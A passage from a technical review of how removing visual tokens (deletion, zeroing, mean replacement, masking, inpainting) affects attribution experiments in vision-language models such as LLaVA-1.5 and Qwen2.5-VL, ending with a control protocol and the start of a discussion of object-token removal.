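All three operations remove nearly all the evidence of the object. Zeroing also lowers the second number from 2.00 to 1.46, although that number said nothing about the object. (The background's new weight of 0.73 matches the object's old weight only because the two logits differ by 1 in both cases.)

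*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, describes the same difference in general terms. It splits a head's output into a reference mean and a deviation that depends on the input. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean replacement removes only the deviation.

### Deletion

Deleting a set of tokens $R$ rescales all the remaining weights by the same factor:

$$\alpha'_{mn} = \frac{\alpha_{mn}}{1 - \sum_{k \in R} \alpha_{mk}}$$

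Deleting the object tokens increases a head's other attention weights by about 5% if the object tokens had 5% of the weight, and tenfold if they had 90%. The side effect is therefore largest in the heads that attended most to the object, where tokens that had little weight now contribute much more. Attention knockout rescales the weights in the same way, as *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, but only for the chosen links and layers. Blocking every link from the object tokens to later tokens, in every layer, would give the same answer as deleting them, provided the remaining tokens keep their positions.

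That condition matters because the logit depends on how far apart two tokens are. Most current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position number. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Aware Position Embeddings for Visual Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the logit as

$$z_{m,n} = \frac{(W_q x_m)^\top \, \mathcal{R}(n-m) \, W_k x_n}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

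where $x_m$ and $x_n$ are the token vectors, $W_q$ and $W_k$ the query and key matrices, $d_h$ the length of a query, and $\mathcal{R}(n-m)$ a rotation that depends only on the distance.

After a deletion, the software can either renumber the remaining tokens or leave gaps. *VPRune* (2026) gives both rules. If $P$ tokens come before the image, and the $i$-th remaining visual token was originally number $q_i$, renumbering puts that token at position $P + i$. Leaving gaps puts it at $P + q_i$ and starts the question at the same position as if nothing had been deleted. The gaps exist only in the numbering, so they add no computation.

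In LLaVA-1.5, a row of the grid has 24 tokens, so each patch comes 24 positions before the one directly below it. Deleting a block of tokens four wide and three high and renumbering the rest moves the neighbours to the left and right of the block from five positions apart to one. Everything before the block moves 12 positions closer to the question. Removing most of the image causes much worse distortion. With 128 of the 576 tokens left, spread evenly, a row has only about five tokens, and a step of 24 positions spans between four and five rows.

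Wang and colleagues pruned 77.8% of the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B and compared keeping the remaining tokens' original positions with renumbering them. On RefCOCO, where the model has to locate an object from a description, accuracy was 30.4% with the original positions and 3.9% with renumbered ones. Renumbering did slightly better on MME, a benchmark of general perception, scoring 1,370 against 1,325. Wang and colleagues attribute the MME result to rotary embeddings, which tend to weaken attention over long distances, so text tokens attend less to an image that is further away.

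For a removal experiment, though, the original positions are the right reference because they keep every remaining pair of tokens as far apart as in the full input. The extra points on MME come from moving the image closer to the question, which is a separate intervention from the removal.

Other studies agree about localisation but not about general questions. *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning* (2025) recovered much of the lost localisation by restoring the tokens' original positions. *Reroute, Don't Remove* (2026) found that renumbering substantially reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance on both RefCOCO and general question answering. In *Efficient Video Sampling* (2025), whether keeping the original positions or renumbering worked better depended on whether the model had received further training on pruned inputs.

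Some newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL, give each visual token separate position numbers for time, row and column. *Where and How to Prune* (2026) shows that attention in these models depends on the differences between tokens' positions along all three axes. An experimenter who deletes tokens from such a model should therefore keep the remaining tokens' position numbers unchanged.

An experimenter can also delete every visual token. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* that this does not turn the model back into the language model it was built on. On multiple-choice exam questions without images, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 39.8% correctly, while Vicuna, its original language model, answered 53.9%. LLaVA was also more overconfident, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.42, compared with 0.20 for Vicuna.

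The missing tokens probably explain only a small part of that difference. When Kim and colleagues added generated pictures meant to help with the exam questions, LLaVA's accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points. It seems more likely that training on images had changed the language model itself.

Their experiment on questions about photographs is better evidence that the absence of visual tokens matters. LLaVA answered 88.3% of the questions correctly with the photograph and 72.3% with a written description of it. With a new picture generated from that description, it answered 84.4% correctly, although the picture could add no reliable information about the original photograph.

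### Zeroing

A vector of zeros looks like the plainest way to represent nothing. What it does depends on whether the model's attention layers have biases, which are constants added after a matrix multiplication. Vicuna, the language model in LLaVA-1.5, belongs to the LLaMA family and has none. If an experimenter zeroes a visual token at its input, the first layer proceeds as follows:

1. The layer divides the vector by its root mean square, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The vector stays zero.
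2. The three matrices turn it into a zero query, a zero key and a zero value, and rotation leaves these unchanged.
3. Later tokens compare their queries with the zero key and get a logit of 0. They give the empty token a weight proportional to e⁰ = 1 but receive nothing from it.
4. The empty token's own query gives a logit of 0 with every token it can attend to. It therefore attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens, and the layer adds the average of their values to it.

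So the zeroed token stays at zero only until the end of the first attention step. At position 300, it receives an average over 300 tokens, most of them from the image. That average may be a short vector, but the next normalisation scales it up to the usual length. The token then has ordinary queries, keys and values, and later tokens can take information from it. To keep it at zero, the experimenter must zero it again after every layer.

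If the experimenter zeroes all 576 visual tokens, those tokens can draw content only from the few prompt words that come before them. Each one receives the same average of those words, differing only in scale. From the second layer on, the question therefore follows several hundred nearly identical vectors made from the start of the prompt, which is not much like having no image.

The empty token's share of the weight also varies between heads. If the background's logit were 5 instead of 1, the empty token would get less than 1% of the weight. If the background's logit were −1, the empty token would get 73%, and the head would pass on very little.

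Most of this changes when the attention layers have biases. Qwen2.5-VL adds a bias to the query, key and value, so a zeroed token has the key bias as its key and the value bias as its value. Other tokens give it a weight that depends on their queries, and the value vector they receive from it is always the same. If the key bias produced a logit of 1.5 in the example above, the zeroed token would get 62% of the weight and the background 38%. The zeroed token's own attention would no longer be even, because its query wouldn't be zero. Zeroing a token is therefore a different intervention in Qwen2.5-VL than in LLaVA-1.5.

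The effect of zeroing also depends on whether the zeros go in before or after the projector. LLaVA-1.5's projector has biases too, so it turns a zero vector from the encoder into a constant, nonzero visual token. InstructBLIP, an older vision-language model, has a larger module between the encoder and the language model, with its own learned vectors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* that zeroing InstructBLIP's visual features barely changed its word probabilities, which they attribute to those learned vectors. A removal effect near zero in such a model doesn't show that the answer was independent of the image.

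### Mean replacement

Mean replacement avoids the empty vector by putting a typical one in its place. Neo and colleagues calculate theirs from all the visual tokens of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They chose it to preserve the norm, or length, of the visual tokens, which is typically much greater than that of text tokens. But averaging shortens vectors unless they all point in the same direction:

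$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i \right\rVert \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert e_i \rVert$$

Mean replacement preserves the norm only approximately, and how well depends on how similar the model's visual tokens are to each other. Two vectors of length 10 at right angles have a mean of length 7.1, and two opposite ones cancel out. For a large number of vectors of equal length $r$, the mean has a length of about $r\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ is the average cosine of the angle between two of them. If $c$ is 0.25, the mean token is about half as long as a real one.

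A shorter token vector doesn't by itself weaken the first attention step in a LLaMA-type model, because the layer normalises every vector beforehand. But each layer then adds an update to the token, and an update of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one. A mean token may therefore lose its original direction faster than a real visual token.

Replacing twelve object tokens with the mean token also gives the model an unusual input, a block of twelve identical vectors, whereas neighbouring patches in a photograph nearly always differ at least a little. An alternative is to use real visual tokens from other images. These have realistic lengths and differ from each other, but they bring in their own content, which could include another dog.

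Researchers also disagree about which tokens to average. In *How Do VLMs Fail?*, Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026) average the visual tokens of the same image at the same layer, so that the replacement keeps the overall visual context. They call this mean a valid point in the space the model has processed, but the average of several vectors need not resemble any of them. The mean also includes the object's own tokens, which make up about 2% of it if the object covers 12 of 576 tokens and half of it if the object covers half the image. Same-image averages can therefore understate the effect of removing large objects, which is a good reason to prefer an average over many images.

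### What the encoder has already mixed

All these operations happen after the encoder has mixed information between patches, so they don't remove what it has already copied from the object to other positions. Masking the object's pixels prevents the copying, but the encoder then processes the black or blurred shape as if it belonged to the scene, and the shape's effects spread to other patches. The removal effect of a pixel mask therefore includes both the loss of the copies and the influence of the shape, while that of token replacement includes neither.

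*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures with a red square on the left and a blue one on the right. The experiment replaced the visual tokens of both squares with tokens from a second picture to test whether the model would then treat the blue square as the left one. Replacing only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer, but replacing them together with the strips of background around them did. The encoder had evidently stored the order of the squares partly in tokens that covered only background, so removing an object's tokens may be a poor test of whether an answer depends on where the object is.

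Models probably differ in how much their encoders mix information across tokens. Gupta and colleagues measured the separability of an object's tokens as 0.106 in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.025 in LLaVA-1.5. They suggest that overwriting an object's tokens removes less unique information in LLaVA-1.5. If so, equal removal effects would not mean that the two models depended equally on the object.

An experimenter could separate the two kinds of information by encoding the picture twice, once intact and once with the object masked. Taking the object tokens from either version and the surrounding tokens from either version gives four possible inputs. The input with object tokens from the masked picture and surrounding tokens from the intact one would show how well the model can answer from the copies alone. The mask's shape would still affect the result, but comparing different masks would give some idea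 of how much.

### Which replacement works best

Two recent studies compared replacements directly and preferred different ones. Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, want to save computation. Their method, Patch-to-Prune, keeps every visual token in the sequence but skips the matrix multiplications for these tokens in some layers and fills in stored outputs instead. For each matrix $W$ in layer $\ell$, the stored output is an average over 100 examples:

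$$\mu_{\ell,W} = \frac{1}{100} \sum_{n=1}^{100} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}_n|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{P}_n} a_{\ell,W}^{(n)}(t)$$

Here $a_{\ell,W}^{(n)}(t)$ is the matrix's output for token $t$ of example $n$, and $\mathcal{P}_n$ is the set of that example's visual tokens. Averaging within each example first prevents large images from dominating the mean.

This differs from replacing a visual token at the input. The stored outputs include keys and values, so in an affected layer the text tokens receive the same average value from every visual token. But the layer only adds its results to the token's vector, which still contains the original visual information, so the next unaffected layer can use that information again.

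Chowdhury and colleagues compared replacing visual-token outputs with the mean, zeros, random noise and the output for a randomly chosen real visual token. They applied each replacement to more and more layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, starting from the first, and tested the model on spatial relations, the presence of objects and science questions. The mean preserved accuracy most consistently. Zeros and noise caused larger immediate losses, especially on the science questions. Real outputs sometimes did as well as the mean, but the result depended on which token was chosen. The paper plots these results without a table of values, so the size of the mean's advantage is hard to judge.

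To decide which layers to skip, they work inwards from both ends of the model and test accuracy on another 100 examples, with a limit on how much it may fall. With mean replacement and a 3% limit, four models kept about 94% of their accuracy on average and needed 55% less computation. The layers they could not skip were mostly in the middle, roughly 14 to 21 of the 36 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

A limit of 5% was too loose for that model. Its accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 77.3% to 18.2% on the full test set, and its accuracy on yes/no questions about objects fell from 87.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On one set of spatial questions, accuracy stayed at 85%. So even the best replacement is harmless only for some layers and tasks, and 100 examples were too few to tell which.

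Zhao and colleagues have the opposite aim. Their method, SAFE, reduces hallucinations, here meaning statements that the image doesn't support. At each step of an answer, SAFE runs the model once with the visual features and once with zeros in their place. It then calculates $\Delta_t(w)$, the removal effect of the whole image on the log-probability of each candidate word $w$. SAFE penalises words with a low $\Delta_t(w)$, because the model would have written them without the image. The method works best if the second run contains no visual information.

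Zhao and colleagues compared four replacements for the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5, using part of MMHal-Bench, which has 96 open questions and uses a GPT model to rate answers from 0 to 6. Zeros scored 3.55, a "no image" vector trained on 100 images scored 3.48, shuffled visual tokens scored 3.22, and random noise scored 3.15. They think the shuffled tokens did worse because they still contained enough information for the model to use. That seems right, since shuffling removes a picture's layout but keeps all its patches, and a model can still find a dog among shuffled tokens.

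However, the 0.07 difference between zeros and the learned vector is weak evidence for zeros, given so few questions and a single automatic judge. All four versions also scored far above ordinary decoding, which reached about 1.5 on the full benchmark, so the choice of replacement mattered much less than the method itself. The score is only indirect evidence of whether zeroing measures dependence on the image. When Zhao and colleagues used $\Delta_t$ to tell hallucinated words from supported ones, it correctly ranked a random pair, one of each, about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

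The two preferences are compatible because the studies have different goals. Chowdhury and colleagues want the model to behave as before, so they benefit from keeping whatever visual tokens have in common. Zhao and colleagues want the largest possible contrast with the intact image, and a replacement that also disturbs the model can increase that contrast. Neither comparison tested whether a replacement removes the object's content and changes little else, which is what an experimenter needs to find out what an answer depends on.

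Gupta and colleagues come closer, because they replaced the tokens of particular objects in Qwen2.5-VL-3B once with a mean and once with zeros. They measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell, and compared questions the model had originally answered correctly with those it had got wrong. With mean replacement, the two groups hardly differed on questions that offer a choice, such as whether a chain is black or yellow, which they took as a sign that the model answers such questions mostly from language. With zeros, the groups differed by 0.43 standard deviations (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence of a real difference, since they tested several types of question, but it shows that the choice of replacement can affect which explanation researchers reach.

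The clearest numbers come from image encoders tested outside any assistant. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, studied register tokens, which are extra tokens that represent no image patch and where the encoder can store general information. They replaced the registers after every layer, so zeroed registers stayed at zero. In the encoder DINOv3, zeroing lowered classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%, while replacing the registers with averages, matched noise or registers from other images kept it within 0.1 points of the original. Accuracy therefore depended on having typical values in those positions, but not on the registers of that particular image.

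They also replaced the encoder's summary token, which the classifier uses to produce its answer. The mean reduced accuracy to 0.1%, as zeros did, because the summary is different for every image. The same comparison would be useful for object tokens in an assistant. If zeros change the answer but a mean token doesn't, the answer probably depended on having a typical token in that place, and the experiment has not shown that it depended on the object.

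## False effects caused by unfamiliar inputs

A photograph with black squares, or a list of visual tokens that contains twelve zero vectors, is unlike anything the model saw in training. If the answer changes after such an edit, the lost evidence or the unfamiliar input may have caused the change. The removal effect is positive in both cases, so we can't tell the cause from its size alone.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar inputs can lower a classifier's accuracy. Their classifier, a ResNet-50, correctly labelled 76.68% of the ImageNet test photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell by 76 percentage points, to 0.5%. When they trained the same type of network from scratch on photographs altered in this way, it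 reached 63.53%, only 13 points below the original accuracy. Those 13 points may understate the real loss of evidence, since the new network could have learned to use details that the original ignored, but most of the original drop evidently came from unfamiliarity rather than a lack of evidence in the remaining pixels.

### Missingness bias in image classifiers

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term missingness bias and studied how classifiers respond to masked pictures. It compared a ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) with a vision transformer of similar size (22 million) on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. A ResNet slides small filters over the picture, so it needs a complete rectangle of pixels and the experimenter has to fill every hole. A vision transformer processes a list of patches, as the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 does, so the experimenter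 can drop patches before the first layer.

Jain and colleagues divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They blacked out patches for the ResNet and dropped the same patches from the transformer's input, leaving the remaining patches with their original position codes. They removed patches in three different orders: random, most salient first, and least salient first.

When half of each photograph was blacked out at random, many of the ResNet's answers fell into a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. A grid with scattered black squares looks like a crossword, so the network seems to have been classifying the mask. Its answers also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first. By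 the time a quarter of the picture was black, most of its new answers had little to do with the original ones. The transformer kept its answers for much longer, and when one did change, the new answer was usually related to the original, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm.

This comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, so Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with blacked-out pixels. It was still much steadier than the ResNet, though less steady than with dropped patches. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the type of network, and the rest from dropping patches instead of blacking them out.

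The bias also affected explanations. LIME, a popular explanation method, hides random combinations of patches, records the classifier's output each time and fits a linear model that gives every patch a weight. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours. For the ResNet, the top-ranked patches under two colours agreed hardly more often than random selections. They then removed the top-ranked patches to see how fast the ResNet's answers changed. The answers changed about equally fast whether the ranking came from the ResNet itself, a second ResNet, the transformer or chance. When they dropped patches from the transformer's input instead, its own ranking clearly changed answers fastest, and the random ranking changed few.

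### Evidence from vision-language models

All of these results come from image classifiers. The encoder of a typical vision-language model is a vision transformer, so black patches may disturb it less than they disturbed the ResNet. However, the language model that receives its output can also react to unusual vectors and, unlike a classifier, can write about the mask itself.

Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna (2026), in *Ablate-to-Validate*, tested how vision-language models react to unusual vectors. They didn't replace the visual tokens of the image. They replaced additional "thought tokens", which some recent models produce before they answer and which are supposed to hold intermediate visual information such as depth. The prompt, the image and the number of tokens stayed the same. Two of the models were CoVT and Mirage:

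| Accuracy (%) after replacing the thought tokens with | CoVT, 2D questions | CoVT, 3D questions | Mirage, spatial planning | Mirage, depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same tokens | 76.26 | 80.83 | 76.25 | 26.08 |
| Zeros | 58.97 | 69.00 | 51.50 | 8.06 |
| Plain random vectors | 21.39 | 19.00 | 74.75 | 18.82 |
| Random vectors with the statistics of the model's own tokens | 74.65 | 79.17 | 76.25 | 22.85 |

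CoVT apparently needed vectors of a familiar kind in its thought-token positions but made little use of what was in them. Replacing the thought tokens with zeros lowered its score on the 2D questions by 17.3 points. Replacing them with random vectors that had realistic statistics lowered it by only 1.6 points, although those vectors contain no more information about the picture than zeros do. An experimenter who had tried only zeros or only plain noise would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how much CoVT relied on the tokens' content.

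Mirage's results on depth are even clearer evidence of a false effect. Each question asks which of three, four or five marked points is closest to the camera, in equal numbers, so guessing would score 26.1% on average. Mirage scored 26.08% with its own tokens and 8.06% with zeros in their place. It was already at chance, so it had no useful depth information to lose. Zhang and colleagues count an answer as wrong if they can't extract a label from it, so the score most likely fell because the zeros often stopped Mirage from giving a usable answer. They interpret the fall as a sign that depth questions are highly sensitive to the tokens.

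In another model, the contents of the thought tokens did affect accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write its depth information as codes from a fixed list. Random codes from the list lowered its accuracy from 71.24% to 51.34%, and the correct codes raised it to 80.64%. Unfamiliar vectors can't explain the fall, because the random codes came from the list used in training. The gain from the correct codes also suggests that the model's answers depend on which codes it receives.

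Tokens that cover an object in the image may behave differently from thought tokens, because the image remains available when an experimenter replaces the thought tokens. The results show that replacing tokens with zeros or noise can produce large false effects in a vision-language model, but not how large those effects are for object tokens.

### Why the cause of the change matters

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) accepts that, for a single trained model, replacing part of the input is clearly what changed the answer. Its objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its training data. On an out-of-distribution input, the output also depends on accidents such as the random starting weights, because training never corrected their effect on such inputs.

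One example is a text classifier trained to predict the sentiment of single words. To explain its output for "awful", an experimenter replaces the word with a mask token and measures how much the output changes. The classifier was not given the mask token during this training, so its output for that token is largely arbitrary. The measured importance of "awful" is therefore the difference between a learned number and a largely arbitrary one, and it could change if the classifier were trained with another random seed.

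Hase and colleagues also compared five ways to remove words from the inputs of text classifiers. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words and treated a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the input was less strange. The two best methods were blocking attention to the removed words and replacing them with the mask token. Replacing words with zero vectors reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token, and deleting them reduced it by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention.

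The differences almost disappeared when the classifiers had seen inputs with missing words during training. For each example in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy with words missing. This lowered accuracy on normal inputs by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

This training also made explanations look worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts, Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words and kept the ones whose removal lowered the classifier's confidence most. Removing the best sets lowered confidence by an average of 55.8 points in normally trained classifiers, but by only 31.6 in the specially trained ones. The researchers think unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set that pushes the confidence to an extreme. If so, the mask searches of Chen and colleagues and of Gu and colleagues carry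 the same risk.

### The shape of the hole

Missingness bias usually makes a removal effect too large. A hole can also make the effect too small, because its outline reveals something about what used to be there. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. If the experimenter masks exactly the object, the hole is on the same side as the object was, so a classifier trained on pictures masked this way can get every answer right without seeing any of the object.

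They describe the problem with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much one learns about $A$ from knowing $B$. If $x'$ is the masked picture, $M$ the mask and $C$ the correct class, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how well a classifier trained on masked pictures can do. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the experimenter wants to know. The second term is the information in the mask, and the third is what the mask would add to the masked picture. If the hole is plain black, the mask is visible in the picture, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

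Rong and colleagues tested how much information the masks contain using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They computed masks with several explanation methods and trained a classifier on the masks alone, without pixel values. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full photographs.

The 80% figure is for a classifier trained to read masks, which an ordinary assistant has never learned to do. But an assistant may still recognise an object from a mask that follows its outline, a problem that Goldshmidt's rectangular masks avoided. A block of identical mean tokens could also reveal where an object was. For a question about left and right, a second hole of the same shape on the other side would keep the assistant from inferring the answer from the hole's position.

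### Answers that come from context

A model may also infer the missing object from its surroundings. If a picture shows a desk with a monitor and a mouse, the model can guess that the hole between them contained a keyboard. The removal effect is then close to zero, even if the model used the keyboard when it was visible.

How often this happens depends on the object and the pictures. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) dropped one patch at a time from ImageNet photographs and divided the average effect of patches outside the object's bounding box by that of patches inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the surroundings mattered more per patch. For certain classes, several models depended strongly on the surroundings in many photographs, often because of watermarks or typical backgrounds. Removing single patches can miss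 evidence that several patches share, both in the object and in the background.

Jain and colleagues ran a related test on 21,634 photographs of people from COCO. They removed the people and checked whether the classifiers still reported the same objects in the rest of the image. The transformer, with its patches dropped, was more consistent than the ResNet, whose patches they blacked out. Some of the changes in labels may reflect missingness bias, but others may reflect a sensible use of context, since a person in sportswear is real evidence for a tennis racket that is hard to see.

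### Large masks and saturated scores

When a mask covers most of a picture, the score may already be so low that removing anything else hardly changes it. Hooker and colleagues measured 0.5% accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels at random. No ranking of pixels could lower accuracy much further, so a test at this level can't tell good rankings from random ones.

In *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) present ERCR, a method that maps the image regions supporting each word of a caption. They test a map by deletion and insertion, scoring the word by its log-probability while the rest of the caption stays fixed. Their curves cover all mask sizes, but the figures they tabulate are for the top 10%, 20% and 30% of the pixels. They emphasise small masks because large masks, unnatural baseline images and saturation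 could otherwise dominate the result. Small changes are also easier to interpret, because the score responds almost in proportion to them.

Liang and colleagues don't test this reason, but their results for Qwen2-VL-2B support part of it. When they restored pixels, ERCR's advantage over CAM, an older method, shrank from 0.42 at 10% to 0.25 at 20% and 0.09 at 30%, as would be expected if the score were approaching its ceiling. When they removed pixels, the advantage grew from 0.33 to 0.35 and then 0.44. Saturation therefore seems to be a problem for insertion well before 30%, but not for deletion even at 30%.

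A small mask cannot remove a large object. A dog that fills a square 200 pixels across covers 35% of a 336 × 336 picture. If an experimenter masks only 10% of the picture, most of the dog stays visible and the model may still recognise it. Removing the whole dog requires a large mask, so the experimenter has to measure the false effects in some other way.

### Remedies and their limits

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The experimenter removes the supposedly important pixels from all training and test pictures, trains new networks on the altered pictures and measures their accuracy. A test on artificial data, in which only 4 of 16 inputs contained information about the answer, illustrates the benefit. The experimenters removed the 12 useless inputs first. The original model's accuracy fell quickly even though it had lost no useful information,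 while the retrained models' accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one we wanted to explain, a limit that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. If the picture shows two dogs and the original model used the left one, a retrained model can learn to use the right one. Retraining is also slow. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues needed about 3,900 seconds to evaluate one explanation method with ROAR and 33 seconds with an alternative that requires no retraining. ROAR is hardly practical for a vision-language model with billions of parameters. Hase and colleagues avoided the need for a second model by adding incomplete inputs to the original training, but this only helps if developers do it before they release the model.

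A ROAR score can also improve when the explanation has not become more informative about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred explanation maps before using them as masks. Blurring can't add information about the model, because it uses only the map, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Masks made from blurred maps remove compact regions, which destroys more of the image's content than removing scattered pixels does, so the score depends partly on the mask's shape.

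Inpainting makes the edited picture look more natural by filling the hole with something that fits the surroundings. ROAD, a simple version from Rong and colleagues, replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. This makes the mask much harder to detect and the tests more consistent. With a fixed fill colour, ranking eight explanation methods by removing the most important pixels first had almost no correlation with ranking them by removing the least important first (−0.01 with retraining). With the averages, the correlation was 0.61. Results with and without retraining also agreed well, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders, so Rong and colleagues consider retraining unnecessary. Evaluations still use ROAD, including the one in *Spectral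 Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026). But Song and colleagues found that blurring the explanation maps also improved ROAD scores, in 78 of 81 comparisons.

Averaging neighbouring pixels works for filling scattered gaps, but it leaves a smooth smear across a hole the size of a dog. A generative model can fill that hole with a convincing sofa, but it can also add a cushion or a cat, and this new content may change the answer. In the text experiments by Hase and colleagues, filling gaps with plausible words from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. The new words may have changed the meaning of the sentences, although the accuracy figures alone can't confirm this. When using inpainting, it helps to look at the filled pictures, or at least a sample of them, to check for unwanted additions.

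Blur doesn't add new objects, but it leaves coarse evidence. Jain and colleagues found that they could still roughly tell what many completely blurred photographs showed. Blur also reduced the ResNet's missingness bias without removing it. With a blurred baseline like the one Xing and colleagues preferred, a small effect may therefore only mean that colour and rough shape were enough for the answer.

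Dropping tokens requires no fill colour. The best evidence that it also avoids most of the bias is an experiment in which Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half of the patches missing. The ResNet then behaved very differently on masked pictures, while the transformer behaved much as before, so incomplete lists of patches can't have been very unfamiliar inputs for it. Kang and colleagues conclude that dropping a token keeps the input within the range the model can naturally process. That is plausible for one patch out of 196, but less certain when an experimenter drops hundreds.

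In a vision-language model, dropping visual tokens also affects attention weights and token positions, as described earlier. Dropping patches before the encoder prevents them from passing information to their neighbours, but the language model still receives fewer visual tokens than it did in training.

### A protocol for removal experiments

Since every method of removal can cause false effects, an experimenter has to estimate them with controls. The most important control is matched random removal. The experimenter removes the same number of tokens elsewhere in the picture, in the same way, and repeats this for several random positions. The corrected effect for an object's region $R$ is

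$$\Delta_R^{\text{corrected}} = \Delta_R - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_{R_k}$$

where $R_1, \dots, R_K$ are the random regions. If the object's effect is 2.0 and the random regions average 0.3, about 1.7 remains that the mere act of removal doesn't explain. A rank comparison is also useful. With 19 random regions, the object's effect would be the largest of the 20 by pure luck only 5% of the time.

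The random regions should match the object in shape as well as size. Song and colleagues removed half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs and trained new classifiers on what remained. Accuracy was 71.0% when they removed scattered pixels and 28.2% when they removed one random rectangle of the same area. If removing a compact object were compared with removing scattered tokens, the object would look important just because of its shape.

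Random regions often contain only sky or wall, so a matched region that covers an object the question isn't about is a stricter test. If an object covers more than half of the grid, no region outside it is as large, so the effect of removing it is hard to interpret.

Next, the experimenter should use at least two baseline values, preferably ones that fail in different ways. For pixels, black tends to exaggerate the effect and blur tends to understate it, so a large effect with both is convincing. For visual tokens, the mean token and real tokens from other pictures are a good pair because their drawbacks differ.

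The object-removed control measures how often the model can answer from context alone. The experimenter paints the object out of the picture, asks the same question and notes which answers are still correct. Suppose a model identifies 100 objects, fails on 60 of them after token replacement, and can still name 25 with the object painted out. If those 25 are all among the 40 it still identified after token replacement, they should be left out of the count, because the model could name them without seeing the object. The replacement then destroyed 60 of the 75 identifications that depended on seeing the object, or 80% instead of 60%. The painted-out copies need checking, since a leftover shadow would make an answer look as if it came from context.

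Finally, the replacement checks of Zhang and colleagues can be adapted from thought tokens to object tokens:

| Replacement | What it tests when applied to object tokens |
|---|---|
| The same tokens, written back | Whether the code works; no answer should change |
| Zeros | Whether the model reacts to empty vectors |
| Random vectors with realistic statistics | Whether the answer depends on the content or only on having typical vectors there |
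| The object's first token, repeated | Whether one token is enough or the differences between tokens matter |
| Tokens with known content | Whether the answer follows the content |

For thought tokens, Zhang and colleagues ran the last check by inserting the correct depth information. For an object, one could replace the tokens of a dog with those of a cat from another picture, matched in size and position. If the model then answers "cat", the answer depends on what the tokens contain. Damage to the input could easily stop the model from answering "dog", but it would rarely make the model answer "cat".

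## Removing the tokens of a single object

Neo and colleagues designed the experiment that later studies of object tokens copied. In 2024 they replaced the visual tokens at an object's position with a mean token and checked whether LLaVA-1.5 could still identify the object. In the abstract of the ICLR 2025 version, they report that removing object-specific tokens lowers identification accuracy by over 70%. They had to replace neighbouring tokens as well to get a loss that large, and the loss also depended on how they asked about the object.

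### The original experiment

Neo and colleagues chose simple photographs from COCO, with fewer than four annotated objects and a small target object that was the only one of its kind. They made a copy of each photograph with noise over the target, and kept the photograph only if the model identified the target in the original but not in the noisy copy. This left 4,318 photographs.

They then compared five ways of choosing the tokens to replace:

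- the object tokens, on average 12.6 of the 576
- the object tokens plus one or two rings of neighbouring tokens
- "register tokens", background tokens with unusually long vectors, which in some encoders store information about the whole image
- random tokens
- the tokens with the highest integrated gradients

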